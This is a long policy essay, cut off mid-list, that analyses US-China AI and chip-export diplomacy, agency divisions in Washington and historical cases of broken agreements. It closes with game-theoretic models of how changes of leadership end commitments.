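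By the end of May, Trump was accusing China of violating the truce because it was slow to license exports of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. The Commerce Department had restricted sales of chip-design software. It is hard to tell how much of this quarrel the Huawei guidance caused, since Beijing had its own reasons to hold back rare earths. Negotiators repaired the truce in London in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues export rules, joined the American team after not taking part in Geneva. Washington later lifted the software restrictions but seems to have left the Huawei guidance in force.

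The timing suggests that BIS was following its own schedule. It issued the warning together with a decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May, so BIS needed to announce its decision by then whatever happened in Geneva. It may have added the Huawei warning to show that it was not easing its stance on China. There is no sign that Trump had taken a position on Ascend chips and then changed it. The warning could have been deliberate pressure, but a government that wanted leverage would more likely have issued it before the deal than the day after.

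### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to comply with US limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 anyway, which stopped sales. In July, soon after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the government said it would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (quoted in Croucher 2026, *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"*).

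Beijing responded to this concession by discouraging purchases. China's cyberspace regulator publicly summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security risks in the H20, and regulators pressed technology companies to stop ordering it. According to anonymous accounts in the press, Lutnick's words had insulted Chinese leaders. That may be true, but Chinese officials who already wanted a domestic chip industry had good reason to avoid a dependence that Lutnick had just described as addiction.

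Trump went further in December 2025, when he said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, if the US government received 25 per cent. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 chips of this class for companies with Chinese ties, according to congressional figures in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). This was about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Few of Nvidia's chips reached China. Nvidia told investors that Beijing had restricted purchases, and Croucher put Nvidia's H200 shipments to China at under 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the latest reported quarter.

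Agency interests explain little of this policy change, because the same Commerce Department, under the same secretary, administered both the April restriction and its reversal in July. Trump's changing views explain more. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in Axios that Huang had largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that selling China weaker chips keeps it dependent on the United States and discourages it from developing its own.

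Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the third explanation. In July 2025 he said that the H20 had been a negotiating chip in Geneva and London. A month earlier he had told Congress that the United States was not exchanging chips for rare earths. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and officials often later describe a retreat as a plan. But if Chinese officials believed the July version, they had reason to retaliate against each new American control in the hope of negotiating its removal.

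### Subsidiaries and rare earths

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed firms. Until then a listed firm could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule appeared two weeks after trade talks in Madrid. China's commerce ministry later complained that Washington had introduced a string of new restrictions in the twenty-odd days after those talks. It singled out this rule, saying it affected thousands of Chinese companies.

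On 9 October China greatly widened its controls on rare earths and added new ones on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Some of the new controls would have applied to foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, but after he and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, each government suspended its measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 each extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, as the Bureau of Industry and Security notice and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) show.

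Neither government has repealed its measures, and either could let them return in January. On the same day, China extended a separate suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations. The commerce ministry said the extension carried out the consensus of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The year's first AI dialogue took place during that round. Officials who are supposed to agree on warnings about AI accidents are therefore working alongside others who exchange two-month suspensions of export controls.

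American commentators disagreed about why Beijing imposed its October 2025 controls. Some thought Chinese leaders saw the subsidiary rule as an attempt by hawks in Washington to wreck the truce, while others thought Beijing used the rule as a pretext for controls it had already prepared. The Chinese ministry's statements don't settle the question, because the ministry attributed the rule to the American government as a whole. But the October controls were long and technical, so officials had probably begun drafting them well before 29 September.

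The American motive is no clearer. An enforcement agency would want to close the subsidiary gap for its own reasons. But Washington suspended the rule when Beijing suspended its own controls, as a government would do with a measure it had designed as pressure. This is weak evidence, because almost any restriction can be traded away once the other side has retaliated, whatever the original reason for it. Trump may have given the rule little thought until China responded.

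### Bessent's claim about a Chinese negotiator

Six days after China announced the rare-earth controls, Bessent called Li Chenggang, a Chinese vice minister of commerce and leading trade negotiator, "unhinged" and said that he had perhaps gone rogue. According to Bessent, Li had come to Washington uninvited in August and threatened that China would cause global chaos if the United States went ahead with port fees on Chinese ships. Trump had already posted that Xi "just had a bad moment".

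Little evidence supports Bessent's suggestion. A vice minister could hardly have produced a set of national export controls by himself, though he might have made a threat on his own initiative. Li also took part in the next round of talks, in Kuala Lumpur, ten days after Bessent's remark. Chinese leaders would be unlikely to send an official who had just defied them on something so important.

Jervis hypothesized that governments see too much central planning in their rivals. Bessent made the opposite mistake if he believed what he said, but he may not have. By blaming a subordinate, he gave Xi a way to suspend the controls without admitting that Xi had misjudged the American reaction. He also let Trump meet Xi two weeks later without appearing to reward a direct challenge.

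### Trump and "both sides", November 2026

Under the chip controls, Chinese companies could not import Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres abroad. American officials also suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, which the company denies.

Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion three times in 2026, in May, in August and on 5 November, according to Caputo and Curi's six senior sources. In their account of the November meeting, Bessent, the heads of the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative wanted to act, while Lutnick said he needed to check with the president. The group went to the Oval Office, where Lutnick warned that new controls would start a trade war. Trump telephoned Elon Musk and then told the group to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to "develop some options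 and come back". A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest.

Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the resignation drew much more attention to the suspected diversion. Three days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on remote access. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

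The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This threshold equals about 760 H200s, each of which counts for just under 16,000 units. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American-headquartered company. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

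On the morning of Monday 16 November, hours after the order to Commerce, Trump told reporters that he understood "both sides". He described one as "you don't want to insult China" and the other as doing what was necessary, and added, "I'll make a decision" (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*, Washington Post). It was unclear what he still had to decide. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen.

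Chinese ministries responded on 17 November. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" that went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two presidents' consensus, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither statement mentioned the split in Washington or treated the rule as the work of one department.

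A week later China gave up a chance to retaliate. It had been due to reimpose a near-ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and other materials used in chips and weapons, but the commerce ministry extended its suspension of the ban to 27 January 2027 (Wang, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*). The two-month extension was the same length as those China had announced before the remote-access rule. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (Global Times, 2026) quoted a researcher at a Chinese trade academy who called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility".

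Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had doubted that Beijing would react much. He told the Washington Post that the more influential parts of the Chinese government want to end the country's reliance on Nvidia anyway. His forecast held until at least 24 November, but his explanation is an outsider's guess. Beijing might equally have wanted to protect the tariff talks, or thought from Trump's remarks that he would soften the rule. Existing data centres have until mid-February to obtain licences, so Trump could still easily soften the rule before then.

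The administration was probably not staging its quarrel for advantage. Eight days before Trump met Xi, leaks described a cabinet secretary who had failed to carry out three presidential decisions. A government only pretending to be divided would have little reason to make its president look so weak. The rule could have been meant to pressure Beijing, but the scandal at Nvidia and the anger in Congress explain its timing at least as well, and Trump undercut any pressure within hours.

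Whether Lutnick defied Trump is less clear. One official told Caputo and Curi that Lutnick had previously met the president in private to change his mind about the limits. If Trump's approvals were that easy to reopen, Lutnick may have been lobbying a hesitant president rather than disobeying him. Trump's remarks on 16 November support this interpretation. They are better evidence than the anonymous accounts because he made them publicly, and because those accounts appear to come mostly from Lutnick's opponents.

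The Commerce Department did take some action. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May in which BIS reminded exporters that they need licences to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Shortly before the November rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was completing it, which fits poorly with the claim that others had to write it. The most likely explanation is a combination of the department's resistance and Trump's indecision. As long as Trump hesitated, Lutnick could keep the existing policy in place by issuing nothing.

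### Bessent, Lutnick and their offices

The dispute fits poorly with the maxim that officials' positions depend on their posts. Bessent leads the trade talks and the AI dialogue, which both need Chinese cooperation, so his post gives him a reason to leave the chip controls alone. Yet he said that the Treasury and three other parts of the government had wanted Megaspeed on an export blacklist for months, but that "Commerce has the pen". Lutnick, whose Commerce Department enforces the controls, warned of a trade war.

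The Commerce Department also exists to promote American business, so a defender of the maxim could argue that Lutnick's position still fits his post. But if the post is consistent with either position, it can't be used to predict which one its holder will take, which was Bendor and Hammond's complaint about the whole model. A comparison with the previous secretary is more damaging to the maxim. Under Gina Raimondo, President Biden's Commerce Secretary, the same department introduced the chip controls in October 2022 and tightened them repeatedly. If the post shaped its holder's views, Lutnick should have argued much as she did.

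Other explanations fit the split at least as well. Croucher attributes it to conviction, saying that Bessent's camp wants to deny China advanced technology, while Lutnick thinks selling it some technology creates a dependence the United States can exploit. The two men are also personal rivals, since both lobbied Trump for the Treasury job in 2024.

Business interests may also be involved. *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times investigation which found that Lutnick's family firm, Cantor Fitzgerald, had worked with data-centre companies that serve Chinese clients. The firm acted as a sales agent for a share offering by one such company, which is building a site in Malaysia that may serve the Chinese company Tencent. Lutnick handed the firm to his sons, and these links do not show that it influenced his decisions.

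The two men's power came more from their offices than from their opinions. Lutnick had no allies in the Situation Room on 5 November, but he could delay the outcome because only his Commerce Department could issue the rule. When the Treasury and the National Security Council took over the drafting, they still needed Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to publish it.

Bessent's position is also less hawkish than the quarrel suggests. On 15 November he opposed a bipartisan bill to tighten the chip controls, saying "We have all the rules we need". The same day, BIS announced the rule his department had helped to write. After the Shenzhen summit he said sales of older Nvidia chips such as the H200 needed no further restrictions, although Nvidia had by then stopped shipping the H200 to China. Nine days later Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the government would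 tighten controls if it found that restricted chips had reached China, according to Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

Bessent's views on chips should make his support for the incident channel somewhat more convincing to Beijing. AsiaOne reported that he told CNBC American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He is therefore unlikely to want the channel merely to please China. But Chinese officials can't expect progress in his AI talks to bring them better chips, because Lutnick's department would have to grant the licences even if Bessent offered the chips.

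## When negotiators promise what their agencies do not deliver

Bessent does not control chip licences. Negotiators often have this kind of problem, because they depend on other people to do much of what they promise.

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, gave the standard account of the problem, which he called a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign counterparts at one table and, at a second, with the legislators, agencies, interest groups and advisers at home who have to accept the result. Putnam called their acceptance "ratification", a word he used for any decision needed to endorse an agreement or carry it out. Both a Senate vote and an air force's decision to follow a new rule count.

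A negotiator's "win-set" is the set of agreements that would be accepted at home, and a deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap. Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how quickly each must report a serious AI incident. American agencies would accept any deadline up to 96 hours, and Chinese agencies any deadline of at least 48, so anything from 48 to 96 hours would work. If the Chinese military then gains a veto and refuses anything under 72 hours, China's negotiators can no longer agree to a faster deadline, which can help them get a slower one. If the military insists on at least a week, the win-sets no longer overlap and no deal is possible.

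A small win-set also makes an agreement more likely to collapse after negotiators reach it. Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which the negotiator can't get the agreement approved or carried out. In the trade talks of the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a way of valuing certain imports, but Congress refused to abolish it. A heavier penalty can deter voluntary defection but does much less to prevent involuntary defection, because the people who decide whether to comply may not be the ones penalized. Outsiders can also find it hard to tell which kind of defection has occurred.

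### When division helped

Putnam's main example is a successful agreement, reached at a summit in Bonn in 1978. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus of 1 per cent of national output, Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices from controls by the end of 1980. The governments carried out nearly all of the agreement. In each government, a minority of officials already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and used the foreign pressure against colleagues who had been blocking it. American negotiators occasionally invited their counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports.

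A divided government can have a larger win-set, the range of agreements it could ratify, than a united one. Putnam imagined two possible agreements, A and B. If 45 per cent of the people who must ratify would accept only A, 45 per cent would accept only B, and 10 per cent would accept either, either agreement would pass with 55 per cent. If 90 per cent would accept only A, B would fail. By this reasoning, Beijing could benefit from the officials in Washington who want more oversight of advanced AI, and those officials could benefit from Chinese demands.

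The Bonn summit also shows how a promise can survive domestic opposition. Congress kept blocking the end of oil price controls, but Carter could remove them gradually by administrative action, and in April 1979 he decided to do so. If the pledge had required action by several departments or a vote in Congress, his sincerity might not have been enough to fulfill it.

### Incapacity and ambiguity

In *On compliance*, the lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) went further in excusing governments that break their promises. They assumed that states generally keep their agreements, rather than break them whenever it benefits them, and argued that counting cases could not settle which assumption is right. They traced much non-compliance to ambiguous terms, to governments that lack the means to do what they promised, and to the time that social and economic change takes. If they are right, the best response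 to a breach is usually to clarify the rule or help the state comply, and punishment may be wasted.

Critics replied that compliance looks good mainly because states sign agreements that require little of them. An agreement that required real sacrifice, they argued, would tempt states to violate it and would need enforcement. The explanations also fit the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution poorly. Its text was clear, its parties had adequate time, and governments with more political capacity complied no better than the rest.

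The argument that agencies fall short for lack of capacity is stronger for AI than it was for air pollution, because neither government yet has a settled way of doing the work. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis suggests that bureaucratic capacity may constrain the US-China dialogue more immediately than mistrust does, though it accepts that mistrust remains fundamental. But incapacity can be a choice, since a government that wanted to comply could fund and staff the responsible office, and a counterpart can reasonably ask why it hasn't.

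### Five agencies

Suppose an agreement requires five agencies to comply, and each does so with probability 0.9. If one leader effectively decides for all of them, the chance that all five comply is also 0.9. If they act independently, it falls to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, even though each agency is as reliable as before. For five independent agencies to have a 0.9 chance of all complying, each would have to comply with probability 0.98.

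The result depends on what the agreement needs.

| The agreement works if | Agencies act independently | Agencies move together |
|---|---|---|
| All five comply | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| At least four comply | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| At least one complies | Above 0.999 | 0.90 |

Independence is harmful only where every agency is essential. A warning that needs five offices to sign off will often fail, whereas one that any of five offices may send will almost always arrive, unless a single order silences them all. (It may also arrive five times, in five versions.)

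A breach is also weaker evidence of bad faith when a government's agencies act independently. Suppose Beijing thinks Washington is as likely to be sincere as to be planning to cheat, and that a cheating government always commits a visible breach. After seeing a breach, Beijing should put the chance that Washington is sincere at 0.29 if American agencies act independently, but at only 0.09 if they act together.

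Real agencies are somewhere in between. They share a president and a budget process, so their failures will tend to coincide. The figure of 0.9 is invented, and an agency that loses something it values under the agreement could be far below it.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It provides for no inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

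Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected to the United States in 1978, described the Soviet decision to sign the Biological Weapons Convention in his memoir *Breaking with Moscow* (1985). He wrote that the Foreign Ministry wanted the convention for its propaganda value. The military disliked it and insisted on developing the weapons further, but told the diplomats to go ahead because nobody would find out without international controls. The Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, approved this approach.

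Within about two years of signing, the leadership had ordered a large expansion. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent molecular biologist, had argued that the Soviet Union needed to apply new genetic techniques to weapons. The resulting organisation, Biopreparat, looked like a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, and the Defence Ministry kept its own laboratories. Together they eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

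According to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), secrecy rules kept the programme hidden from most of the Soviet government, including many of the diplomats who defended the country's record abroad. Even insiders could be misinformed. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote that he believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he toured former American sites in December 1991.

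Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. The following May, the American and British ambassadors took his allegations about the Soviet biological weapons programme to Anatoly Chernyaev, Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Chernyaev replied that the information might be wrong, or that Gorbachev might know about the programme, or that he might not. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who oversaw the arms industries, sent Gorbachev a memo about it. Gorbachev therefore knew by then at the latest, but the Soviet government went on denying that the programme existed. Alibek claimed that Gorbachev had approved a plan for it years earlier.

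The original breach was deliberate rather than a result of internal division. The top leadership chose both to sign the convention and to violate it, and according to Shevchenko, the army and the diplomats had settled their disagreement before the signing. Division had a narrower effect, which was that some diplomats could deny the programme sincerely. Foreign officials could therefore have learned almost nothing about the leadership's intentions from how honest its negotiators seemed.

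The last stage looks different. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end. That September, his government agreed to let American and British experts visit Russian sites. The experts saw several civilian sites but never the main military laboratories, and some of the officers who had run the programme kept their influence. The most likely explanation here is that Yeltsin couldn't make his armed forces comply, or had too many other troubles to try very hard.

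### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva. North Korea would freeze its reactor at Yongbyon, which could produce plutonium for bombs, along with a reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction. International inspectors would monitor the freeze. The United States would arrange for North Korea to receive two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003, and would supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The two governments would move towards normal relations.

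Eighteen days after the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994, Republicans won both houses of Congress, and many of them thought the deal rewarded blackmail. They didn't cancel it, but they kept appropriations tight and attached conditions to them. South Korea and Japan had agreed to pay for most of the reactors promised to North Korea, leaving the United States to find the money for the promised oil. When oil prices rose, the budget fell short, the consortium that ran the project went into debt, and shipments repeatedly came late. Washington put off any substantial easing of sanctions until 2000. Builders poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002, when they should have been nearly finished.

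Pyongyang caused some of the delay itself. It resisted accepting South Korean-designed reactors. Then, in September 1996, one of its submarines ran aground on the South Korean coast while returning for agents it had landed there, which set the project back again.

North Korea also began to acquire equipment for enriching uranium, a separate route to a bomb, probably in the second half of the 1990s. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan helped. American officials confronted the North Koreans about it in October 2002 and said afterwards that the North Koreans had admitted it, which North Korea denied. The oil shipments stopped after November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

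The late oil deliveries are close to a pure case of involuntary defection, because the officials who negotiated the Framework wanted to deliver the oil and spent years trying to find money for it. The reactor delays are a less clear case. Some people in Washington reportedly expected the North Korean regime to collapse before anyone had to finish the reactors, and a government that expected this would have had little reason to hurry.

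Divisions within North Korea's government explain almost nothing about its uranium enrichment, because no agency could plausibly have bought centrifuges abroad without the approval of the country's leader, Kim Jong Il. Ambiguity in the Agreed Framework helped North Korea pursue enrichment but doesn't excuse it. Although the Framework named the plutonium plants and did not mention enrichment, it committed North Korea to implementing an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment facilities.

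Nobody outside Pyongyang knows whether Kim meant to cheat from the start or wanted insurance against a partner that kept missing its deliveries. The dates of the purchases are too uncertain to settle the question. North Korea did keep the part of the bargain that inspectors could see, since the plutonium freeze held for eight years. A truthful American explanation that Congress was to blame for the late oil would have mattered little to Kim, because he still didn't have the oil.

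### The Pentagon's order to purge Anthropic

An AI agreement would require armed forces to stop using certain systems, or to use them only under certain conditions. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to make its own forces stop using one company's models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models without assurances that they would not be used for domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its work to another provider. "This decision is final," he wrote, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

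The original six-month deadline for removing Anthropic's products was 27 August. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave the armed forces 180 days to remove them, CBS News reported. That moved the deadline to 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) described a nearly identical memo dated 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The later memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

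The services moved at different speeds. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Marines would not use Anthropic's Claude models in Maven, a military system for analysing intelligence. The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. In July its research laboratory told contractors to remove everything by 1 September. Within a month the Air Force told them to "stand by" because they did not have to remove anything for the moment.

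The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, disclosed that reversal. It also reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was still using versions of Anthropic's Mythos model on an "experimental" basis to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Senior NSA officials had argued that repairing flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos. A former senior official said that shutting it down would have been "unilateral disarmament".

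Officials said the NSA had permission, so it was not exactly defying Hegseth. But DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June that parts of the agency had lost access to the latest version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits. The Air Force's retreat also had an ordinary explanation. Anthropic had sued, and the "stand by" message warned that the guidance could change again with the litigation. A judge in San Francisco ruled for the company in the summer, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon, two to one, in September. In October, seventeen former officials asked the appeals court to rehear the case (Vincent, 2026).

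By August, Pentagon officials said they had carried out the order almost completely, replacing Claude in close to 100 per cent of the military systems that had used it on classified networks. Compliance was high on computers the department controlled but slow where it depended on contractors, some of whom could not easily tell whether a program they had bought relied on Anthropic. This is the kind of incapacity Chayes and Chayes described, and a treaty that banned a type of model would face it immediately.

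The exemption matters more to a foreign government than the missed dates. A cabinet secretary gave his own department an order, with the president's public support, and the agency with the best use for the product still got an exemption. If Washington promised Beijing to limit AI systems that can break into networks, the NSA would be among the agencies that had to comply, and its officials could make the same argument against complying.

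The dispute also bears on the Shenzhen understanding. The Treasury Secretary announced that humans would be involved in major military decisions, but the Defense Department would have to turn that into rules for commanders. Chinese officials might notice that the same department had blacklisted a company that wanted assurances about human control of weapons. Hegseth said he objected to a supplier setting limits on the government, which suggests that he would resist limits written by outsiders, and he may regard Treasury diplomats as outsiders too. The episode doesn't prove that he wants autonomous weapons.

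China's Foreign Ministry has even less control over the country's armed forces, which answer to the party leadership. The ministry's slow response to China's 2007 anti-satellite test suggests that Chinese diplomats may learn late about a breach they have to explain.

### Provinces and laboratories

Beijing relies on provinces and cities to enforce many of its rules, and their leaders have had strong reasons to favour growth. In a 2005 article, Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to win promotion. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu disputed this in 2012, finding that connections to top leaders mattered and growth did not. Even if they are right about promotion, local officials still gain tax revenue, investment and prestige from growth.

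Local officials in China undermined the central government's campaign for cleaner air between 2013 and 2017. Local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement. Officials in Xi'an had cotton gauze stuffed into the air intakes of monitoring stations. Compliance improved once the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed the local authorities.

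An AI agreement could create the same temptation. Guizhou, a poor province in the south-west, has based much of its development plan on data centres, and Anhui has backed the AI company iFlytek. If China agreed to report every computing cluster above a certain size, a local official might help a favoured company register one large cluster as several small ones. The comparison with pollution is weaker for the most advanced models, because smog came from thousands of factories, while only a few companies can train these models and central officials can watch them directly. China's civil nuclear industry, where national regulators work alongside international inspectors, may be a better guide to how an agreement on those models would work. The provinces would matter more in an agreement about chips and data centres.

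Private laboratories are a harder problem, because they hold the models and usually learn first when something has gone wrong. Anthropic's refusal shows that a laboratory may turn down even its government's largest agency when refusing does it great harm. Anthropic wanted tighter limits than the Pentagon did, but another company could just as easily refuse a limit that Washington had promised Beijing. Washington can compel a laboratory when it wants to, as it did in June, when a Commerce Department order pushed Anthropic's models off the market. But it can't order a company to report an accident that officials don't know about.

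If an agreement requires five agencies and five laboratories to comply, and each does so independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten will comply is 0.35.

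## How changes of control end commitments

Even when every agency and laboratory complies, a promise is secure only while the same people, with the same aims, run the government. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the type shift problem. In game theory, a state's "type" is the set of characteristics that others cannot observe directly, such as how much its leaders would gain from breaking a promise. In most models of signalling, including Fearon's, each state's type is fixed from the start. A type shift occurs when a state's aims change after it has made a promise, because its leaders or their views have changed.

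An election can end a commitment, but a leader can also change course without leaving office. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt signed a fifteen-year friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971 and cancelled it in 1976.

### Why a sincere signal can fail

Patell and Guest model an extreme case in which State A is about to develop AI powerful enough to dominate its rival, State B, and B must decide whether to start a preventive war before that happens. The game has three steps.

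1. A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and B does not. A signals restraint by accepting a penalty *m*, which it will pay if it ever uses its new power against B.
2. B sees the signal and either attacks or waits. A war costs each side *c*.
3. If B has waited, A acquires the power and decides whether to use it. An aggressive A gains *V*<sub>D</sub> from dominating B, minus the penalty. A restrained A gains nothing from it. B loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is larger than *c*.

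If B waits and A holds back, both score zero. While types are fixed, peace can last if the penalty, *m*, is at least as large as *V*<sub>D</sub>, the value of domination to an aggressive A. For example, if domination is worth 8 and the penalty is 10, even an aggressive A would lose 2 by using its power, so B can safely wait without knowing A's type.

Patell and Guest then add a probability *p* that a restrained A turns aggressive between the signal and the arrival of the new power. By waiting, B now risks an expected loss of *p* × *V*<sub>B</sub>, while attacking costs *c* for certain. B therefore waits only if

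*p* ≤ *c* / *V*<sub>B</sub>

If B would lose 2 from a war and 10 from being dominated, it tolerates a risk of domination of up to 0.2. Above that it attacks, even if A was sincere and B believed A.

The condition follows only under an unstated assumption that the new leaders value domination at more than *V*<sub>D</sub> or feel less of the penalty. Otherwise, a penalty large enough to stop a government that was always aggressive should also stop one that has just become aggressive, and *p* would not matter. In the example, the penalty would not stop leaders who valued domination at 12, or leaders who valued it at 8 but felt only half the penalty.

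A new leader could plausibly have different aims from the one who made a commitment, or feel less of the penalty for breaking it. Patell and Guest suspect that leaders' aims may drift towards aggression as dominance comes within reach, and that rivals will expect this. They also describe a "power shift" problem, in which AI could make a country so rich and strong that a penalty that looks heavy today would later seem trivial. A new leader may also feel less of the penalty because an audience cost falls mainly on the leader who made the promise. A president who drops a predecessor's agreement has not personally broken his word, and may have won votes by promising to drop it. Sunk costs help even less, because money that one government spends to prove its good intentions is no evidence of its successor's intentions.

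The same comparison applies to milder choices, including those that arise under US-China understandings on AI, which are not meant to prevent a war of this kind. Suppose Beijing can either rely on an American promise or pay for a safeguard, such as a crash programme. It should rely on the promise only if the chance of reversal is below the cost of the safeguard divided by the loss a reversal would cause. If the loss would be 10 and the safeguard costs 0.5, the chance of reversal must be below 5 per cent. A cheaper safeguard lowers this threshold and so makes a state harder to reassure.

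Patell and Guest argue that regular diplomacy can renew a reassurance and give the other side evidence that aims have not changed. They add that a rival may need reassurance only until it catches up in AI or gains some other advantage, so even a temporary promise can be useful.

### How long a promise lasts

Suppose a commitment has a 15 per cent chance of reversal each year. Its chance of lasting ten years is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 per cent. If two institutions must agree to a reversal, and each independently has a 15 per cent chance of being willing in a given year, the yearly risk falls to 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25 per cent. The chance of lasting ten years rises to about 80 per cent.

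That result depends mostly on the assumption that the two institutions decide independently. A president and a Senate majority from the same party often want the same things. If the second institution is willing to leave 60 per cent of the time when the first wants to, the yearly risk is 9 per cent, and most of the protection disappears.

| Who must agree to reversal | Yearly risk | Lasts 4 years | Lasts 10 years | Time until survival is a coin toss |
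|---|---|---|---|---|
| One institution | 15% | 52% | 20% | About 4 years |
| Two institutions that often agree | 9% | 69% | 39% | About 7 years |
| Two independent institutions | 2.25% | 91% | 80% | About 30 years |

A yearly risk of 15 per cent compounds to 48 per cent over a four-year presidential term. In the United States, much of that risk falls on a single day, when a new president takes office. A promise made early in a term is therefore much safer in its first years than the yearly average implies, and one made near the end is much less safe. Biden, for example, met Xi in Lima about two months before leaving office. Trump's promises from autumn 2026 have a little over two years before the next inauguration, although he could change his mind sooner, as he did on chip sales.

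The yearly risk of a type shift also limits how long the rival can wait. If State B tolerates a 20 per cent chance of a shift and the risk is 15 per cent a year, B can wait about sixteen months.

### Cooperation under the threat of reversal

The prospect of a reversal can also wreck an agreement before anyone has lost power. The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation between parties who are tempted to cheat, shows how. In each round, two states choose whether to keep an agreement or break it. The model uses four payoffs:

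- *T*, the temptation, goes to a state that cheats while the other complies.
- *R*, the reward, goes to each state when both comply.
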